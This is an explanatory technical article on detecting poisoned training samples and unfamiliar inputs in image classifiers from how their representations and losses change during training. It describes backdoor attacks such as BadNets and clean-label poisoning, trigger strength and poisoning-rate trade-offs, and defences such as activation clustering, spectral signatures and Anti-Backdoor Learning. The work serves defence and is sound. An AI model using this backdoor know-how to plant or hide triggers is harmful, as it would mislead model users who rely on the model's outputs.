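# Detecting poisoned and anomalous inputs from how their learned representations change during training

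## What is a feature trajectory, and what is it meant to detect?

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. As the weights change, the network's internal encoding of each input changes too. A feature trajectory is the sequence of a single input's encodings at one chosen layer, from early in training to the end. Researchers collect these trajectories because inputs that someone has tampered with, or that look unlike the rest of the data, may follow a different path from ordinary ones, which could make them detectable.

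The usual test case is an image classifier, a network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. It works in layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the picture and $a_i$ is the vector of activations that layer $i$ produces, called the layer's representation of the picture, or its hidden features. In an image network, the early layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into shapes.

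Training uses labeled pictures. A loss function gives each picture a number that is high when the network assigns a low probability to the picture's label, and the training algorithm changes the weights to reduce the total loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and most networks need many. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. A series of checkpoints lets researchers run the same picture through the network as it was after the first epoch, the tenth and the last.

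### Poisoned data and backdoors

Training sets are often too large to inspect, and much of their content comes from unknown sources. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting altered samples in the training set. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the classic example of a backdoor using road signs. They copied pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed its label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost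 no sign of the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training samples the attacker altered.

The road-sign attack is dirty-label poisoning because the attacker changed the labels. Its weakness is that a person inspecting the data can see a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that such samples are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss of every image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. The roughly 300 images with the highest loss included about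 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one on average.

Clean-label poisoning leaves the correct label in place. Adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures does little on its own, because the model can already learn the label from the rest of the picture. When Turner and colleagues tried it at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. They got the attack to work by first making the pictures harder to classify, either by blending them slightly towards another class or by adding small perturbations that raised the loss of a separate classifier. Detectors that look for a mismatch between picture and label have much less evidence to use against such attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested the vast majority only against dirty-label attacks.

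Some trajectory methods are meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the network was trained on and involve no attacker. For example, a road-sign classifier given a photograph of a cat still returns probabilities for road signs, sometimes with high confidence.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each sample a suspicion score and flag the samples above a threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

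Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. In a set of 50,000 images with 1% poisoned, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 475 of the 500 poisoned images. It also flags 2,475 clean ones, so its precision is only 16%.

All three figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false positive rates that a large dataset requires.

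### Detection from the finished network

The first detectors to use hidden features examined a network's representations only once, after it had finished training on the suspect data.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give a poisoned sample and a clean one the same label for different reasons. The network labels a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but a poisoned stop sign by stop-sign features plus the trigger. The method, activation clustering, collects the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample, groups them by label, reduces each group to about ten dimensions and splits it in two with a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even when there is no poison, so the defender still has to judge them. One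 test retrains the network without a cluster and checks whether the new network assigns the removed samples to their given label or to another class. A test that needs less computation compares the clusters' sizes, assuming that poisoned samples are the minority; clean classes tended to split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The defender needs no trusted clean data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

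Spectral signatures, the method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also handles one label at a time. It subtracts the average representation $\hat{R}$ of the class from each sample's representation $R(x_i)$, finds the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most (the top singular vector) and scores each sample by its squared distance from the average in that direction:

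$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The defender assumes a maximum number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many samples, starting with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch. The method also assumes that the poisoned and clean averages lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate under this condition.

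Their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Among the main cases, the least successful removal left 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining still lowered the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Detection can therefore miss some poisoned images and still prevent the backdoor, if too few remain to plant it. However, the procedure has low precision. With a limit of 250, it discards 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

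Abad and colleagues later tested spectral signatures as one of 16 defences, on different datasets and with a wider range of triggers. They found that it often preserved accuracy on clean inputs but left the attack success rate high. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

### Paths through time and paths through depth

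The feature trajectory of an input $x$ is the sequence $h_1(x), h_2(x), \ldots, h_T(x)$, where $h_t(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at a fixed layer under checkpoint $t$. Trajectories are worth recording because two inputs could reach similar final representations by different routes or at different speeds, and the finished network's representations alone would not show this. The literature also uses "trajectory" for other records, which are easy to confuse with this one.

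| Record | What changes along it | What it holds for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Feature trajectory | The weights, over training; the layer stays fixed | A vector of hidden features per checkpoint |
| Loss trajectory | The weights, over training | One loss value per epoch |
| Depth trajectory | The layer; the weights stay fixed | A vector, or a number computed from it, per layer |
| Snapshot | Nothing | One vector from the finished network |

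A feature trajectory might reveal whether an input is unfamiliar to the network. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that unfamiliar inputs stay close to the point where the network's features lie at the start of training, while familiar inputs move away. Its detector approximates this movement by measuring an input's distance from that point in the trained network, rather than tracking the input throughout training.

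A loss trajectory also follows an input through training, but the loss depends only on the model's final probabilities and the label. Two inputs can therefore have identical losses even when their hidden features are far apart. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) uses loss trajectories to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker modifies after training to cause an error. It runs a new input through a series of saved intermediate models, collects the losses, compresses the sequence and passes it to an outlier detector.

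Researchers record losses more often than activations, probably in part because losses take less storage. For 50,000 images and 100 checkpoints, storing one loss per image at each checkpoint takes 5 million numbers. Storing the activations of a 512-unit layer takes 2.56 billion, or about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

Depth trajectories are the easiest to confuse with feature trajectories, since they do consist of hidden features. They follow an input through the layers of one trained network rather than over the course of training. An early detector of this kind was Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED). At each layer, it ranks a set of trusted clean samples by their distance from the new input and records the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the input's predicted class. For a clean input, that sample tends to rank near the top at every layer. A triggered input starts out among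 samples of other classes and moves towards the attacker's target class only in deeper layers, so its sequence of ranks looks different. *TED-LaST* (2025) extends the method to attackers who adapt to it.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fixes a flaw in these ranks, which is that the nearest clean sample can be very far away and still rank first, letting a poisoned input pass as normal. TED++ uses the clean samples to estimate how wide a band each class normally occupies at each layer, and gives any input outside the band the worst possible rank. It then learns the usual patterns in the rank sequences of clean samples and flags inputs that fit them badly. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ averaged an AUROC of 0.967 over nine attacks, against 0.830 for TED, though TED did better on two of the nine. With two images per class, the averages were 0.946 and 0.692.

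De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, applied the depth idea to out-of-distribution inputs but did not test it on poisoned ones. They trained a small model on familiar images only to predict each layer's representation from the one before, and treated large prediction errors as a sign that an input was out of distribution. Adding this signal to a strong detector that uses the final layer lowered the false positive rate at 95% detection in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.33 percentage points on average. They also found that the order of the layers does not behave like time, because predicting backwards through the network was easier than predicting forwards, and the method performed consistently when they put the layers in a different fixed order.

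These are good results for depth trajectories, but they don't show that poisoned samples move differently during training. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that handle both images and text, doesn't show this either, because it uses "trajectory" to mean the successive steps by which a trained model generates its output.

### What the defender must have

Detectors can screen the training set so that the defender can delete suspect samples and retrain the model. They can also screen new inputs once the model is in use and reject those that appear to contain a trigger or fall outside the training distribution.

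To screen a training set, a defender needs access to the data and the ability to train a network on it. Trajectories also require saving checkpoints, or at least logging the losses, during training. Trusted clean samples help, but some methods, such as activation clustering, do not need them. Screening can miss the attacks described in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in which attackers edit a model's weights directly, since these may leave no trace in the data.

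New inputs are harder to judge from training history. The network never trained on them, so their loss falls only because of what it learned from other samples, whereas a training sample's loss also falls because the network fits that sample directly. A new input also has no label, so the defender can compute its loss only against a substitute such as the model's own prediction. Above all, the defender needs the checkpoints. The organisation that trained the model may have kept them, but a user who downloads a finished model usually gets one set of weights.

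That user can still run a depth method with access to the model's internal activations and a few trusted samples. TED++ needs at least two clean samples per class. When Le and colleagues removed 40% of the classes from the clean set and substituted the most probable remaining class for a missing one, average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

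## Why would a poisoned or unfamiliar input move differently during training?

A training step that lowers the loss on one picture also moves the representations of other pictures, including those outside the training set, because they all depend on the same weights. How far a picture's representation moves depends on how much the picture has in common with the samples the network is still fitting.

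### The speed of a feature

Let $F(x)$ be the representation of input $x$ at the chosen layer, and let $\theta$ be the weights of all layers up to that one. The training samples are $x_1, \ldots, x_M$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss over all of them. The derivation below follows *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which applies it to unfamiliar inputs, but it holds for any input. It treats training as continuous in time, with time $t$ equal to the number of steps times the step size.

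Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

These weights affect the loss only through the features of the training samples, so the chain rule splits the gradient into one term per sample:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(\frac{\partial F(x_m)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \partial_m \mathcal{L}$$

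Here $\partial_m \mathcal{L}$ is short for $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial F(x_m)$, the change in the loss for a small change in the features of sample $m$. The features of any input $x$ move because the weights move:

$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt} = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta} \, \frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives the speed of the feature:

$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Theta(x, x_m)\, \partial_m \mathcal{L}, \qquad \Theta(x, x_m) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta} \left(\frac{\partial F(x_m)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top}$$

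The pull of sample $m$, $-\partial_m \mathcal{L}$, is the direction its own features would have to move to reduce the loss. This pull shrinks as the network fits the sample. The same pulls act on every input, and $\Theta$ determines how strongly each one affects $x$.

$\Theta$ is the gradient similarity kernel, also called the neural tangent kernel. If $F$ is a single number, $\partial F(x)/\partial\theta$ is a list with one entry per weight, giving the change in $F(x)$ for a small change in that weight. The kernel is the dot product of two such lists, one for each input. It is large when the same weight changes would move both inputs' features in the same direction, and zero when a training step on one input doesn't change the other's features. If $F$ has 512 entries, $\Theta(x, x_m)$ is a 512-by-512 matrix.

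The kernel usually changes during training because it depends on the current weights, as defined in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). In the limit of infinitely wide networks, it stays fixed. The equation is also exact only for infinitely small steps. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) gives the error of a single real step as on the order of the step size squared. This is small for one step, but such errors could matter over a long run. Ren's analysis also leaves out the momentum that many training algorithms add.

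### Similarity in real networks

The kernel often matches ordinary visual similarity. When Ren trained a digit classifier for one step on a picture of a 4, the predictions for a 9 shifted much more than those for a 0. Ren also found that the kernel's size changed a good deal over about 1,000 epochs, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable after the first 30 or so. These measurements concern the network's outputs, not its hidden features.

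In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) computed the kernel for trained image classifiers, again from outputs. The kernel was roughly block-diagonal when arranged by class, with large values between samples of the same class and small values between samples of different classes. Their detector flags an input as out-of-distribution when little of its gradient lies in the space spanned by the classes' average gradients. Such an input has little of the class-specific similarity that training samples share.

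### A worked example

A model with three weights is enough to show how a poisoned input's representation can move during training. Let $F(x) = w \cdot x$, with all weights starting at zero. Because the model has only one layer, its feature and its output are the same number. In a deep network, the hidden features are separate from the output. The later layers determine how output errors change those features, and these layers also change during training.

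The training set has 100 samples:

- 98 clean samples at $(1, 0, 0)$, with label $+1$
- 2 poisoned samples at $(1, \alpha, 0)$, with label $-1$

The first coordinate represents the ordinary content of a picture and the second represents the trigger, whose strength is $\alpha$. The third coordinate never appears in training. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(F(x) - y)^2$, averaged over the 100 samples, where $y$ is the label.

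Since $\partial F(x)/\partial w = x$, the kernel is just the dot product of the two inputs. It equals 1 between two clean samples, 1 between a clean and a poisoned sample, and $1 + \alpha^2$ between two poisoned samples. The derivative $\partial_m \mathcal{L}$ is $(F(x_m) - y_m)/100$, which at the start is $-0.01$ for a clean sample and $+0.01$ for a poisoned one. The initial speed of a poisoned sample's feature is therefore:

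$$98 \times 1 \times 0.01 \;-\; 2 \times (1 + \alpha^2) \times 0.01 \;=\; 0.96 - 0.02\alpha^2$$

The clean samples pull the poisoned feature up towards $+1$, and the two poisoned samples pull it down towards $-1$. With $\alpha = 3$, its initial speed is $+0.78$, so it starts by moving with the clean data, away from its own label. With $\alpha = 10$, the initial speed is $-1.04$, so it moves towards its label from the start. The two pulls balance at $\alpha \approx 6.9$.

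The rest of the path follows from a standard result, which *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) reviews: training a linear model on squared loss splits into independent modes, each closing its remaining error exponentially at its own rate. The rates here are the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.02\alpha \\ 0.02\alpha & 0.02\alpha^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

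which is the average of $x x^{\top}$ over the training set, restricted to the first two coordinates. They are about 1.00 and 0.18 for $\alpha = 3$, and 2.04 and 0.96 for $\alpha = 10$. (These learning rates are properties of the data, separate from the step size that engineers also call the learning rate.) Solving for the poisoned feature gives:

$$\alpha = 3: \quad F(t) \approx -1 - 1.15\,e^{-1.00t} + 2.15\,e^{-0.18t}$$

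$$\alpha = 10: \quad F(t) \approx -1 + 0.07\,e^{-2.04t} + 0.93\,e^{-0.96t}$$

| | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed of the poisoned feature | $+0.78$ | $-1.04$ |
| Highest value it reaches | $+0.40$, at $t \approx 1.35$ | 0, at the start |
| Time until clean samples are within 0.1 of their label | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Time until poisoned samples are within 0.1 of theirs | 17.5 | 2.3 |

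With the weaker trigger, the poisoned feature reverses direction because the clean samples' influence weakens. By $t = 1.35$ the clean samples have covered about 71% of the distance to their label, so their errors have shrunk, while the error on the poisoned samples has grown. This detour would also appear in a loss trajectory, since the loss on each poisoned sample rises from 0.50 to 0.98 before it falls. With the stronger trigger there is no detour, and the model learns the poison slightly before the clean data.

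Ren observed the same kind of detour in a four-layer network trained on artificial data with three classes. When a sample looked like one class but was labelled as another, its predicted probabilities first moved towards the class it resembled, then turned towards the given label. Ren calls this a "zig-zag" path and explains it the same way. Similar samples have the most influence on the prediction early in training, and the sample's own label has the most once the network has fitted those similar samples.

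### Why poison may be learned early or late

The initial speed depends on the poisoning rate as well as the trigger. If a fraction $\pi$ of the samples is poisoned, the initial speed in the toy model becomes $1 - 2\pi - \pi\alpha^2$. At a 10% poisoning rate, even with the weaker trigger ($\alpha = 3$), the poisoned samples move towards their own label from the start, at a speed of $-0.10$. At 0.1%, the trigger would need a strength of about 32 for this to happen.

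The product $\pi\alpha^2$ also appears in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), which calculates how strong a trigger must be for a backdoor to succeed. In a linear model, an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times stronger. With an added neuron whose features adapt to the data, the relevant product becomes $\pi\alpha^4$, and the trigger needs to be only about three times stronger. These results describe the trained model rather than how it changes during training, but they suggest that a toy model with a fixed kernel may underestimate how readily a real network picks up a trigger.

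Loss trajectories from a real network mostly fit this pattern. *BackdoorBench* (2024) compared the training losses of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images under three attacks. The poisoned loss usually fell faster, and the gap widened with a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger. The exceptions came from BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger. The network sometimes learned the patch more slowly than the clean data, although the backdoor eventually worked. A likely reason is that random cropping and flipping during training disrupts the patch. The benchmark also measured gradients under an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole picture. Poisoned samples had larger gradients than clean ones, but at a 0.1% poisoning rate they were too few to dominate the updates.

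Poison that the network learns very early can be less dangerous than poison it learns later. In the toy model, training ends with a weight of $-2/\alpha$ on the trigger coordinate, so a stronger training trigger leaves a weight closer to zero. After training with $\alpha = 10$, a new input with a trigger of strength 3 gets an output of $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$, and the backdoor fails. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved for a class of linear models that, when the test trigger has a fixed strength, its influence peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. They observed the same pattern in attack success on ResNet-18, an image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

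Clean-label poison gives the detector a weaker signal. If the two triggered samples carry the label $+1$, their initial speed is $1 + 0.02\alpha^2$, compared with 1 for the clean samples. They start in the same direction as the clean samples but slightly overshoot their label before returning to it, peaking at about 1.08 with $\alpha = 3$ and 1.12 with $\alpha = 10$. The weight on the trigger grows at first and then decays to zero, because the ordinary content is enough to predict the label. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' finding that adding a trigger alone achieved little.

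### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to stay put

The unfamiliar input $(0, 0, 1)$ has a dot product of zero with every training sample, so its speed is zero throughout training, whatever the trigger strength.

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a similar pattern in the hidden features of a real network. The experiment trained a small image network on handwritten digits and tracked the features of its last fully connected layer, both for digits and for pictures of clothing, which the network never trained on. The two groups were indistinguishable at the start, but the digits' features moved faster and the groups soon separated, with the clothing still near the starting point. This result compares groups, so an individual unfamiliar picture may behave differently.

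An input can be unfamiliar to a person and still share a lot with the training data. In the toy model, $(1, 0, 1)$ contains something new but moves exactly as a clean sample does, because the new part adds nothing to the dot product. The input $(50, 0, 0)$ is far from anything in the training set and moves 50 times as fast as a clean sample. The 2020 work therefore limits its claim to inputs of bounded size. It also suggests that the kernel may behave like common similarity measures that decrease with distance. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, found that this decrease is weaker in networks, where distant samples had more influence than under a standard distance-based kernel.

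Real networks also have bias terms, constants that each layer adds to its result, and training changes these for every input. Adding one bias to the toy model adds 1 to every value of the kernel. The unfamiliar input $(0, 0, 1)$ then starts moving at 0.96 and ends at 0.5, half the speed and half the distance of a clean sample. Every other input that shares no coordinate with the training data ends at the same value. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore move during training, but they tend to drift together.

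Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in networks that had finished training. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less familiar, predictions approached a constant close to the best single prediction the network could make without seeing the input. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the features of these inputs shrank in the later layers, so the biases determined most of the output. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) links the pattern to design choices that keep activations or outputs within bounds, and notes that other networks may instead extend their last linear trend, so that outputs grow without limit.

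### Why the two cases need different tests

For a training sample, the sum in the speed equation includes the sample's own contribution, $\Theta(x, x)$ times its error. This term lasts until the network fits the sample's label, so a poisoned training sample will usually travel a long way, as clean ones do. In the toy model, both finish at a distance of exactly 1 from where they started, so a test for small movement would miss the poison. The useful evidence is whether the sample reached its label unusually early or moved towards another class first.

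Neither pattern proves that someone tampered with the sample. The network also learns easy clean samples early, and it typically learns accidentally mislabelled samples and difficult pictures late. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two photographs of harmless moles, one labelled correctly but hard to classify and the other mislabelled as melanoma. The uncertainty in the network's predictions followed almost the same curve for both throughout training.

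For an unfamiliar test input, the natural thing to measure is how far its representation moves during training, because the input does not contribute to the model's updates and has no label for its representation to move towards or away from. The Feature Space Singularity detector approximates this distance.

In the toy model, a new test input that carries the trigger, at $(1, \alpha, 0)$, follows exactly the same path as the poisoned training samples because its kernel values are identical to theirs. It ends far from where it started, so a test based on distance would classify it as familiar. If the trigger is weak enough to cause a detour, the saved checkpoints would show it, but the defender would have to recognise the detour from the path alone.

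## What have experiments seen poisoned samples do during training?

Most experiments on this question recorded losses and averaged them over a group of known poisoned samples. Fewer measured hidden features, and researchers have rarely tracked a single input's features across checkpoints.

### Which samples the network learns first

The best-known result is that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained an image network on each version, and plotted the average training loss of poisoned and clean samples separately. The loss on poisoned samples fell much faster in the first few epochs under all nine attacks, and was almost zero after two epochs under six of them. The network also tended to learn the more successful attacks faster.

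Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this. If a trigger is hard to learn, the attack either fails or needs more poisoned samples, but attackers want to use few. The linear example in the previous section has a similar trade-off, because the trigger's strength and the poisoning rate together determine how early the poison moves towards its label.

Li and colleagues found that deleting the samples with the lowest loss after about five epochs doesn't work. Their loss curves are averages, so some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point, and two of the attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too.

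Their defence therefore widens the gap by changing the training itself. In the early epochs, it replaces the loss $\ell$ of each sample with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Training lowers a sample's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but flips the sign of the gradient when the loss drops below 0.5, which pushes it back up. The loss on clean samples tends to stay near this threshold, while the loss on poisoned samples falls fast enough to get past it. At the end of this stage, the method isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then keeps training on the rest while raising the loss on the isolated samples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. The method doesn't have to find every poisoned sample because its aim is to produce a clean model. Li and colleagues report that the isolated 1% was enough to remove a backdoor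 even when half the data was poisoned.

The isolation step depends on the poison being easy to learn. *BackdoorBench* shows how abruptly it can fail, using Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 samples that *BackdoorBench* isolated with this method were poisoned. At 5%, none were. (Since each class has 5,000 training images, a clean-label attack at 10% alters the entire target class.)

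The benchmark's loss curves sometimes showed models learning the BadNets patch slowly, but Li and colleagues did not see this. The difference is probably due to data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training pictures, which Li and colleagues switched off to avoid weakening the backdoors. If so, whether a model learns poisoned samples before clean ones depends partly on a setting that the defender controls.

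A low average loss can also hide unstable predictions on individual samples. *BackdoorBench* counted forgetting events, in which the network's prediction for a training sample matches its given label in one epoch but not in the next. Under an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole picture, the network forgot poisoned samples less often as the poisoning rate and trigger strength increased. It forgot them more often than clean samples when either was low, and less often only when both were high enough.

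Gradients may explain why a network can learn poison quickly despite this. The benchmark calculated each weight's gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the gradient's mean over a group of samples, divided by its variance over that group. A high ratio means that most samples in the group push the weight in the same direction. The ratio was much higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially in early epochs. This makes sense because all poisoned samples push towards a single target class, while clean samples push towards ten different ones.

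### How separately the network learns the backdoor

When a network learns the backdoor first, later training on clean data usually doesn't overwrite it. In 2024, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues investigated why in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 13 attacks and compared the networks at epochs 10 and 100. At epoch 10, attack success was already between 93% and 100%, while accuracy on clean pictures was only 68% to 82%. By epoch 100, clean accuracy had risen to between 90% and 94%.

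They then separated the two stages completely, training a network on BadNets-poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100 more. Clean accuracy reached 91%, but the attack success rate was still 100%.

Their explanation uses the angle between two gradients. They fed the network a batch of clean samples and a batch of poisoned ones, averaged the loss gradient over each batch and measured the angle between the averages. Let $g_c$ and $g_b$ be the clean and poisoned gradients, $\eta$ the step size and $\varphi$ the angle. To first order, a training step on the clean batch changes the poisoned loss by

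$$-\eta\, g_c \cdot g_b = -\eta\, \|g_c\|\, \|g_b\| \cos\varphi$$

At 90 degrees, the change is zero and the two tasks don't interact. Zhang and colleagues consider about 70 degrees nearly orthogonal in a network of this size.

For BadNets, the angle was 72 degrees at epoch 10 and 79 at epoch 100. For eleven of the other attacks, it was between 61 and 75 degrees at epoch 100. The outlier was the composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary features that already occur in clean pictures. Its angle was 43 degrees, about the same as the 42 reported for a network without a backdoor. The cosine in the formula is 0.19 for BadNets at epoch 100 and 0.73 for the composite attack, so for gradients of equal size, clean training affects the composite attack's loss almost four times as much.

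Zhang and colleagues also examined hidden activations. They picked out the neurons that responded most strongly to poisoned pictures, added random noise to the neurons' inputs and measured how well a straight-line fit predicted the change in their outputs, with 1 being a perfect fit. BadNets scored 0.99 at both epochs, while the composite attack scored 0.72 and then 0.68. Zhang and colleagues link high scores to poisoned and clean samples occupying separate regions of the hidden features, which activation clustering relies on. This suggests that, for many attacks, the backdoor already affects the hidden features by epoch 10.

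These measurements cover whole groups at two checkpoints, so they can't show how any single sample changed between them. Some of the attacks also assume an attacker who can control the training procedure as well as plant samples in the data.

The angle can change a lot without the attack failing. When Zhang and colleagues made the trigger work only on pictures from one chosen class, attack success stayed between 89% and 96%, but the angle fell to between 47 and 53 degrees for all three triggers they tried. This attack requires the network to recognise the chosen class as well as the trigger, so the backdoor shares more of its computation with ordinary classification.

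### When poison has the higher loss

Backdoors of this kind also challenge the claim that models learn poisoned samples before clean ones. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared loss trajectories for two versions of the same attack on CIFAR-10, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. The poisoned loss was always below the clean loss when the square worked on pictures of any class. When it worked only on pictures from one source class, the two losses overlapped, and the poisoned loss was often higher.

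Before the network converged, at around epoch 50, the loss on poisoned samples also varied more from epoch to epoch in the source-specific version than in the ordinary one. After that, it varied less. A likely explanation is that the trigger helps little until the network can tell the source class from the others, which it learns at the same pace as the rest of the clean task.

Gao and colleagues found the reverse order with Narcissus, a clean-label attack: poisoned samples had higher loss than clean ones throughout 400 epochs of training. Narcissus optimises its trigger in advance so that it needs very few poisoned samples, and in this experiment only 25 of 50,000 images (0.05%) were poisoned. With so few samples, the poison contributes little to each update, and the added perturbation may make the images harder to fit. A defence that isolates the samples with the lowest loss would tend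 to miss the poisoned ones.

Individual loss trajectories may not separate poisoned from clean samples even when the average loss does. Gao and colleagues plotted each sample's full loss trajectory as a point for the simple white-square attack at a 1% poisoning rate. They used t-SNE, a method designed to show long vectors in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. The poisoned points were scattered among the clean ones. When the researchers plotted only the losses after convergence, the poisoned points fell in a denser region. Their detector, Telltale, therefore analyses the frequencies in the later losses.

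Li and colleagues looked for the poison in the first few epochs, when its average loss falls fastest, while Gao and colleagues got better separation from the small fluctuations in loss that remain once training has nearly finished. Both results concern the loss, so neither shows how the hidden features changed.

### Comparing hidden features across checkpoints

Hidden features are harder to compare across epochs than losses, because a loss is a single number with a fixed meaning, while the meaning of a feature coordinate can change as the network trains. For example, if training rotates all the features at one layer, a matching rotation of the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs exactly the same.

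For example, suppose a layer has two units, with the centre of class A at $(1, 0)$ and the centre of class B at $(0, 1)$. A poisoned picture labelled B is at $(0.8, 0.6)$, closer to the centre of A. By the next checkpoint, training has rotated all features by 90 degrees and doubled their length, so the centres are at $(0, 2)$ and $(-2, 0)$.

| | Picture stays on A's side | Picture crosses to B's side |
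|---|---|---|
| New position | $(-1.2, 1.6)$ | $(-1.6, 1.2)$ |
| Distance it moved | 2.24 | 2.47 |
| Distance to A's centre divided by distance to B's, before | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same ratio, after | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The distance moved is nearly the same in both cases, but in the first it only reflects a change that affected every input. The ratio changes only when the picture's relation to the classes changes.

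In real training, features drift and grow together, but they don't usually rotate so cleanly. Coordinates can still be meaningful over short periods within a single training run, because each unit changes gradually, but there is no reason for units to correspond between two separately trained networks.

The simplest solution is to use distances to class centres, as in the example. These distances stay the same when all the features rotate or shift together, and taking a ratio of them removes the overall scale. However, poisoned samples may pull the centre of a heavily poisoned class towards them, so it is safer to calculate the centres from trusted samples if the defender has any.

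Another option is to ask which samples are close to each other. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *DeepVisualInsight*, measure the share of an input's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one epoch to the next:

$$\frac{|N_k(x^t) \cap N_k(x^{t+1})|}{k}$$

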